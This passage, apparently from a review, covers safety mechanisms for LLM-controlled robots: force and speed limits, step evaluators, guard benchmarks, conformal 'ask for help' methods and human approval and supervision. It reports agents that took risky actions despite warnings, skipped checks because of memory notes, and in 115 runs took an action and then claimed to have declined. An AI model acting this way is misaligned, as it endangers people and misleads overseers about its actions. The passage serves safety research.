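The last check before contact is on the motor command. In *ARRC*, Vorobiov, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) built an arm that retrieves movement patterns and safety advice, passes them to a language model for planning, and then applies fixed limits to the resulting plan. The gripper can move at most 150 mm per second and 400 mm in a single move, and must stay inside a box 500 mm deep, 600 mm wide and 450 mm high. The software also limits acceleration, joint speed and gripper force, stops steps that take too long, and repeats its safety check every tenth of a second, in which time the gripper can travel up to 15 mm.

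The arm picked up and placed its object in eight of ten trials, and both failures involved an invalid plan. Vorobiov and colleagues report no comparison without the limits, so the trials do not show what the limits prevented. The limits can also cause damage, because the gripper opens when the load on it is too high. This can free a trapped finger, but it also drops a glass bottle if the gripper is holding one.

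Thea limits the movement of the robot's base in a similar way. The robot measures the free space in four directions, and the model receives these distances before it chooses an action. Just before the base moves, the software measures again, shortens a direct move that would go too far, and blocks navigation if no direction is clear. The model cannot skip this check. Because the measurement is new, the check can catch an obstacle missing from the robot's stored map, but it can't detect that the robot is heading to the wrong table. Thea's designers, Wang and colleagues, leave force limits and safety around people for future work.

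Industrial safety rules also rely heavily on limits of this kind. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, covers the robot and the installation around it, and requires a risk assessment for the particular job. Its 2025 revision is more explicit about how reliable safety functions must be, adds cybersecurity requirements, and includes limits on force and pressure for contact with people that were previously in a separate document. One safety function, the protective stop, halts the robot when, for example, somebody walks through a light barrier, and keeps the robot's place in the program so that work can resume.

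The EU Machinery Regulation is binding law and is due to apply from January 2027. It requires machines that act with some autonomy or change their own behaviour to stay within a defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A guard that expands its own memory, as RoboSafe does, might count as such a component if a manufacturer relied on it for safety.

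Limits on force and speed work well against crushing, which requires force, but they don't stop a robot from using the wrong substance. Suppose a robot has to clean a marble kitchen worktop and retrieves the procedure for a steel sink, which calls for an acidic descaler. Acid permanently etches marble. The robot can keep its grip, speed and position within their limits and still ruin the worktop, and a lower speed limit wouldn't prevent this. The descaler may fall outside the "defined task" in the legal sense, but a force sensor cannot detect that.

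### Checks after each step

Robots also need to check whether a step worked. After each manipulation, Thea's evaluator compares the camera images with a short description of the expected result. It does not receive the planner's reasoning or the planner's report of success. In a test with 90 moments from recordings of three robots, the evaluator was right 93.3% of the time. It accepted every success, but it classified 6.7% of the failures and 13.3% of the unfinished actions as successes. Any of these errors could make the robot move on too early.

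Wang and colleagues calculate how much such an evaluator helps if the robot can retry. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, α the chance that the evaluator judges it correctly, and *k* the maximum number of attempts. The chance that a step ends in a true success is

$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

where *r* is the chance that the evaluator reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, and triggers another attempt. With *p* = 0.8, α = 0.93 and up to five attempts per step, the chance of completing a five-step job rises from 0.33 to 0.91.

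The formula assumes that the robot can always try again. In *Learning from Failure*, annotators judged 22% of the failures unrecoverable. If that share of failures ended the job and nothing else changed, the chance of completing it would be about 0.70 instead of 0.91. A wrong manual makes things worse, because every retry follows the same instruction. The evaluator might also fail to detect the hole in the panel, because the screw head sits flush, as the success description requires.

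Some systems are designed to identify why a step failed. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Embodied-Corrector to judge whether a step is complete, name the cause of a failure, decide whether to repeat the step, and describe how. They created training examples by changing one thing in a successful simulated run, such as the height of a grasp, and replaying the step.

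In tests on a real arm, Embodied-Corrector raised the success rate of one policy from 45% to 62% and of another from 51% to 70%, over five tasks with toy cubes, blocks and fruit and 100 episodes for each condition. On simulated failures that it had not seen in training, it judged completion correctly about 80% of the time but identified the cause only 55–58% of the time. In another simulated test, it reduced success on short, simple tasks, apparently because it reworded instructions that the policy could already follow.

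Pan and colleagues save a correction to memory only after the environment has confirmed that it worked. RoboSafe's memory has no such requirement. However, Pan and colleagues kept only recoverable failures in their training data, so Embodied-Corrector was not trained on irreversible ones.

Recovery training in simulators has a similar bias. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used saved snapshots of a simulated scene to let a small model, ERR-VLM, practise repeatedly from the same error. The errors were a misplaced object, an arm blocking the camera's view, and a missing object or container. Practice with feedback raised the model's correction rate from 42.5% to 65.5%. But even the best model tested corrected the error and then finished the job without a new mistake only 26.6% of the time.

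The kind of feedback mattered a lot. When the researchers removed the penalty for mistakes such as misplacing an object, the share of all tasks that the model completed without a mistake fell from 20.9% to 2.8%. The share that it completed with or without mistakes fell only from 34.1% to 32.0%, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would hardly have noticed the difference.

Moving the arm out of the camera's view could also help before an irreversible action, because it gives the robot a better view and is easy to reverse. On a real arm, the trained model did this in 78.7% of the cases where the arm blocked the scene. It never did so before training.

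A check that inspects the result of an irreversible step is too late to prevent the damage from that step, but it may prevent further damage from the same cause. If the robot inspects the outer face of the panel after driving the first screw, it can stop before driving the rest, leaving the owner with one hole to fill instead of several.

### Judgement or fixed limits

Developers disagree about how far safety should depend on the model's own judgement. A software agent can make harmless mistakes in an isolated test environment, but a robot has no equivalent, so Thea's designers use code that the model can't bypass to enforce the rules it must never be trusted to follow. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that a monitor on the final action can still stop the robot when every earlier safeguard has failed.

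The best evidence for this view comes from models that had the relevant information and did not act on it. In the trials by Sun and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 usually read the labels on the bleach and ammonia bottles and still tried to mix their contents. In *The Memory Trap*, notes in the agents' memory led them to skip checks they would otherwise have made, but such notes can't change a force limit in a separate controller.

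The argument for judgement is that a fixed rule can only block a hazard that somebody foresaw. "Turn on the microwave" is the same command whether the microwave contains soup or a fork. AgentSpec's fixed rules interfered little with safe tasks, but they still let agents carry out about two thirds of the hazardous ones. RoboSafe did much better because its guard could recognise the fork and take into account that metal is dangerous in a microwave. Protecting the marble worktop also requires this kind of knowledge.

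RoboGuard combines the two approaches by having a model interpret the rules and a program enforce them. This removes the risk that a planner will ignore a rule, but the model can still misinterpret one. A reasonable principle is to let the model tighten a limit but never loosen it, because wrongly tightening a limit usually only wastes time, whereas wrongly loosening one can injure somebody. The principle needs exceptions, set in advance, for jobs in which stopping is itself dangerous.

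### False alarms, delay and speed

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and works as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 daily mistakes. A check with a false-alarm rate of 18% would needlessly stop nearly 1,800 of the 9,900 correct movements, and the lost time can add up quickly.

That rate is realistic for some current guards, at least when they check whole tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on both safe and dangerous tasks. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, raised false alarms on 18.4% of the safe tasks when it checked plans, but only 2.7% when it worked at the earlier perception stage. Another guard, EMBGuard, raised them on 26.8% when it checked plans as text and 18.1% when it also received the robot's camera image. However,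 the image made the guards more likely to miss dangerous requests.

The same benchmark measured delay on the safe tasks. RoboSafe made them take 20.4 times as long, and RoboGuard 15.05 times. Wang and colleagues, who designed RoboSafe, report a negligible delay: checking and carrying out an action took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds without a guard. A call to a large model usually takes much longer than 0.02 seconds, so their figure may cover only the time to run the guard's finished code, not the time to write it.

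Slow checks are a particular problem while the robot is moving. If a reviewing model takes two seconds to answer, ARRC's gripper can travel 300 mm in that time. Waiting for an answer before each small movement would make most jobs impractically slow. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore concludes that checks at the speed of the control loop must need little computation and be fixed in advance. Slower judgements can come later if the fast part of the system can cope with the delay.

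## Studies of people as the last check

People are too slow to act as a check inside the control loop, but they may be fast enough before a job starts or between its steps. The robot can ask for help when it is uncertain, wait for approval before each risky step, or work while somebody watches and intervenes. Asking for help requires the robot to detect when it is uncertain. Approval requires a rule about which steps are risky and a person who reads the requests, while supervision requires somebody to notice the error in time.

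### Asking when unsure

Language models can be very confident in wrong answers, so a robot can't simply ask whenever its confidence falls below, say, 80%. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the threshold from examples instead. Their system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of plausible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It works as follows:

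1. People label the right next step in *N* example situations, called the calibration set. KnowNo uses 400, which take about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks.
2. For each situation, a language model proposes four possible steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
3. The system scores each example as $s_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the right option. A high score means that the model considered the right option unlikely.
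4. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $\hat{q}$.
5. In a new situation, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

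Suppose there are nine examples and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. The model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. Each score is one minus the probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.65, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35. Somebody then asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.40. The robot keeps both options, so it asks which bowl the person means. If the request names the plastic bowl and the model gives that option 0.92, only one option remains and the robot acts.

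The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined order. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than $\hat{q}$, so the right option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are very inaccurate, because a worse model only produces larger sets and more questions.

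Ren and colleagues ran 50 trials on a real arm that sorted toy food, with a target of 75%. The robot completed 74% of the jobs, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, a mobile robot had the right plan in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the planner receives a correct description of the objects and that the person answers correctly.

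### Adding retrieved examples

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) combined this method with retrieval from a store of 400 past tasks. For each task, people supplied the acceptable options and a language model explained why they were acceptable. The system finds the three tasks most similar to a new request, and the planner uses their explanations to evaluate its own options.

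They tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, on 200 written household tasks, some involving hazards such as a plastic tray in an oven. The target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Right option included | Asked a question | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when it did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Retrieved explanations with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
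| Retrieved explanations alone | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo almost exactly met its target, yet it was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it did not ask. The target is an average over all requests, including the many where a person chose the right option from the list. The last column matters more for irreversible actions, because nobody gets a chance to correct the errors KnowNo makes without asking.

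The planner did best without a statistical guarantee, though the guarantee is still useful because it lets the user set the failure rate. Good retrieved examples clearly helped more here than a well-chosen threshold. The quality of the store also mattered. With another method, which retrieved reasoning the model had produced without any human answers, the planner was wrong in 26.1% of the cases where it did not ask.

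Asking a person to pick from a robot's list of options can itself be dangerous. On tasks chosen for their hazards, the options KnowNo listed included an unsafe one 64% of the time. A person who picks quickly could approve an unsafe option, such as the plastic tray.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) later reduced the number of questions by training the planner to produce smaller sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to the robot's movements. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If several descriptions remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm. On a real arm, asking questions raised the success rate for ambiguous requests by 15 percentage points.

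*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold using complete runs of a task, so it controls the risk that the whole task fails. This accounts for small, doubtful movements that cause problems only several steps later.

### When the guarantee weakens

The ranking argument requires new situations to come from the same source as the calibration set. Updating the document store can break this condition even if people make the same requests as before, because the planner reads different material and its probabilities change. The robot's own actions also change the situations it faces next, which is one reason *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers the condition less plausible for tasks with many steps.

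If the change is small, so is the loss. Let ρ be the total variation distance between the old and new situations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The chance of keeping the right option is then still at least

$$1 - \varepsilon - \rho$$

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this form for its own method. If one request in ten now concerns a product that did not exist at calibration, ρ is at most 0.1, and an 85% guarantee falls to 75% at worst. But engineers rarely know ρ, and Rahaman (2026) writes in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees "collapse" after such a change.

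Changes to the software can matter as much as new products. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, aiming for sets of answers that included the right one 90% of the time. The sets included it 90.2% of the time when calibration and testing used the same settings. The average fell to 63.9% when calibration used a different numerical precision or temperature (a setting that spreads the probabilities out or sharpens them), even though the questions and trained models were the same. These were text tasks, and the effect varied a lot between models and datasets, but an engineer who compresses a planner to fit a robot's onboard computer makes the same kind of change.

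Engineers can restore the guarantee by repeating the calibration after each change. They would have to rerun all the examples and relabel any whose right answer changes because of a new document.

### Why a wrong document prompts no question

Recalibration doesn't help when the retrieved document is wrong. The old shelf manual clearly specifies long screws, so the planner might give that option a probability of 0.97. Only one option remains, and the robot drives the screw without asking. The guarantee still holds because, if the user accepts a failure rate of 15%, the robot can fail on every one of the 5% of jobs that start with the wrong manual and still meet its target.

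A stricter target would make the robot ask about nearly everything. Suppose the user accepts only 2% failures, and in 20 of the 400 calibration examples a wrong manual leads the planner to give the right option a probability of 0.01. The chosen score is the 393rd of 400, which is one of those 20. The threshold therefore drops to 0.01, and almost every option passes.

Experiments with text support the view that models notice missing information more readily than wrong information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to decline if the retrieved passages lacked enough information. When the answer was missing, they almost always declined. When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Adding a second check, which compared the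 answer with what the model had learned in training, cut the rate to 13.3% but also rejected many correct answers. This check would be little help with a shelf version released last month, after the model was trained.

Stated confidence is no better as a warning. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct passage along with two that contradicted it. The models stayed about as confident as with the correct passage alone, although their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. There is some evidence that confidence is more useful when the retrieved text is merely unhelpful. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that confidence became more spread out when every retrieved passage was useless, which could prompt a robot to ask a question. But *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models decline to answer less often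 once they have retrieved text, even when it is insufficient.

A robot could instead ask about the retrieved item. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to keep only the search results that probably come from the right source. If manuals for two versions of the shelf remain, the robot can ask which version is in the box. It can't do this if the store holds only the old version's manual, because it has no second manual to ask about.

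For episodic memory, *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) compares descriptions of the same object from three camera views. If the descriptions differ too much, the system adds further views. This can reveal an entry that is wrong because of a bad angle, but not one that is wrong because somebody has since moved the object, as the descriptions from the old views would still match.

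### Approving each risky step

When a retrieved document is wrong, the main advantage of requiring approval is that the robot must ask even if it has no doubts. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that an agent state the consequences of a high-impact step and ask for explicit approval before taking it. They want a written policy to define "high impact" so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the request.

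*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the case for a fixed rule, although it tested software agents rather than robots. The study gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair had one task the agent should complete and a nearly identical one it should decline or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Models did worst when evidence conflicted, the case most like two contradictory manuals, with an average of 28%. Newer models may do better, but in this group skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at stopping.

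The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the cases that called for changes and 61.8% of those that called only for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

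More information would not have been enough. In 74% of the failures where the problem only came to light during the task, the agents had already received the warning sign and carried on. In 115 runs, an agent took the action and then claimed to have declined. The pause therefore has to come from software the agent can't bypass. A robot's surroundings won't reliably stop it the way the empty account did, because a thin panel offers little resistance to a screw.

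Even an enforced pause does little if people approve everything. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it shows how rarely users break the habit of approving. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had switched from approving each action to watching the agent work.

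People would probably develop the same habit with robots. In the earlier base-rate example, about five alarms in six were false. If the robot asked for approval before each of the 1,000 actions, a person who approved every request without reading it would be right 99% of the time and miss all 10 errors.

The request also has to contain something that can reveal the error. "Drive screw into left side panel?" gives the shelf's owner no reason to refuse. A more useful request would show four things:

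| What the reviewer sees | Error it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The source, with its product and version | A manual for another version or another task | An error within the right manual |
| Its date, and when somebody last confirmed it | An old location or a replaced instruction | A recent record that was wrong from the start |
| A current picture with the matched object marked | The right instruction applied to the wrong panel | Properties that a picture doesn't show, such as hardness |
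| The predicted result, based on fresh measurements | A screw longer than the panel is thick | Anything the prediction leaves out |

For the shelf, the request might read: "The manual is for version 1, but the carton is marked version 2. The panel is 16 mm thick and the screw is 40 mm long, so the point will probably come through." The owner can judge this in a few seconds without knowing anything about robots. But the robot has to measure the panel's thickness rather than take it from the old manual.

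### Watching and intervening

A person who watches the robot can step in without being asked, but has to stay attentive through long periods when nothing goes wrong. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which argues that automation erodes the skills and attention people need when it fails.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight. Without a computer aid, the students responded correctly to 97% of the events. With a usually reliable aid, they responded correctly to only 59% of the events that it failed to point out. They also followed some of the aid's wrong recommendations, even though other instruments that were always accurate contradicted it. The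 percentages for students in a laboratory won't carry over to trained robot operators, but a robot that nearly always works creates similar conditions.

People also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when the car prompted them. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest driver took almost 26 seconds. These takeovers were not urgent, and the average in urgent tests is closer to three seconds.

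Many robot movements are over before a prompted driver would have taken control of a car. The gripper that Vorobiov and colleagues limited to 150 mm per second finishes its longest permitted move, 400 mm, in 2.7 seconds. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres, which probably took only a few seconds. Pressing a stop button is easier than taking control of a car, and an alert operator with a hand on the button might react in under a second. But unlike the drivers, somebody watching a robot follow the wrong manual gets no prompt, and may not see anything wrong until the point of the screw comes through the panel.

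Stopping can also be dangerous. A protective stop suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid needs power to balance and will fall without it. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) describes PRISM, a monitor that warns the operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely, for example because it is holding something or standing on a slippery floor. The researchers used simulation to find such states, and their partner Siemens demonstrated the monitor on a commercial robot just over 1.2 metres tall. An early warning gives the operator time to move the robot somewhere safer, but PRISM monitors only whether the robot can stop safely, so it can't detect a wrong manual.

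Constant supervision also takes more work than helping when the robot asks. Yuan and colleagues compared their robot with a setup in which a person watched every run and intervened when necessary. On a task with a cup, the person controlled the arm for an average of 10% of each run under constant supervision and 6% when the robot asked for help. On a block-insertion task, the figures were 6% and 5%. These percentages leave out the time the person spent watching, so the real difference is larger.

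### Which actions suit a human check

People are useful because they can know things that the robot's documents and sensors don't contain. The owner may remember that the panel is part of a family heirloom, or that somebody moved the heatproof mat yesterday. Some questions, such as which of two bowls the user meant, have no answer in any manual. According to Anthropic, the engineers who reviewed the Mars rover's route had ground-level photographs that the planner lacked. They also had plenty of time. In the trials with toy food, help from people roughly doubled the number of completed jobs.

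How much of this benefit remains in a real job depends on the action. Let $t_h$ be the time a person needs to notice a problem, decide and respond, and $t_d$ the time from the start of the movement until the damage is done. A person can stop the damage only if $t_h < t_d$. If $t_d$ is shorter, the robot has to wait for a decision before it moves, which works only if waiting is harmless. A robot can safely wait ten minutes before drilling, but not while a pan of hot oil is slipping from its grip.

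Human checks also have to be rare. If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, the reviews would take about 83 hours a day. Five requests a day would take two and a half minutes, and the reviewer would be more likely to read them.

The possible loss has to justify the interruption. At $30 an hour, a 30-second review costs 25 cents. If one action in 100 is wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, the review is worth its cost when a wrong action costs more than $50 on average, not counting the delay. Damage to a marble worktop or a risk of injury easily meets that threshold.

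The reviewer also needs to be able to see the error, which isn't possible if the request only repeats the manual. Few people could spot a wrong grip force either, because they don't know how many newtons a particular glass can withstand, so a force limit is a better safeguard there. A person is better placed to check whether the robot should throw away the half-glued model on the bench, because the robot can wait for the answer, the question comes up rarely, and a photograph of the model would show the mistake.
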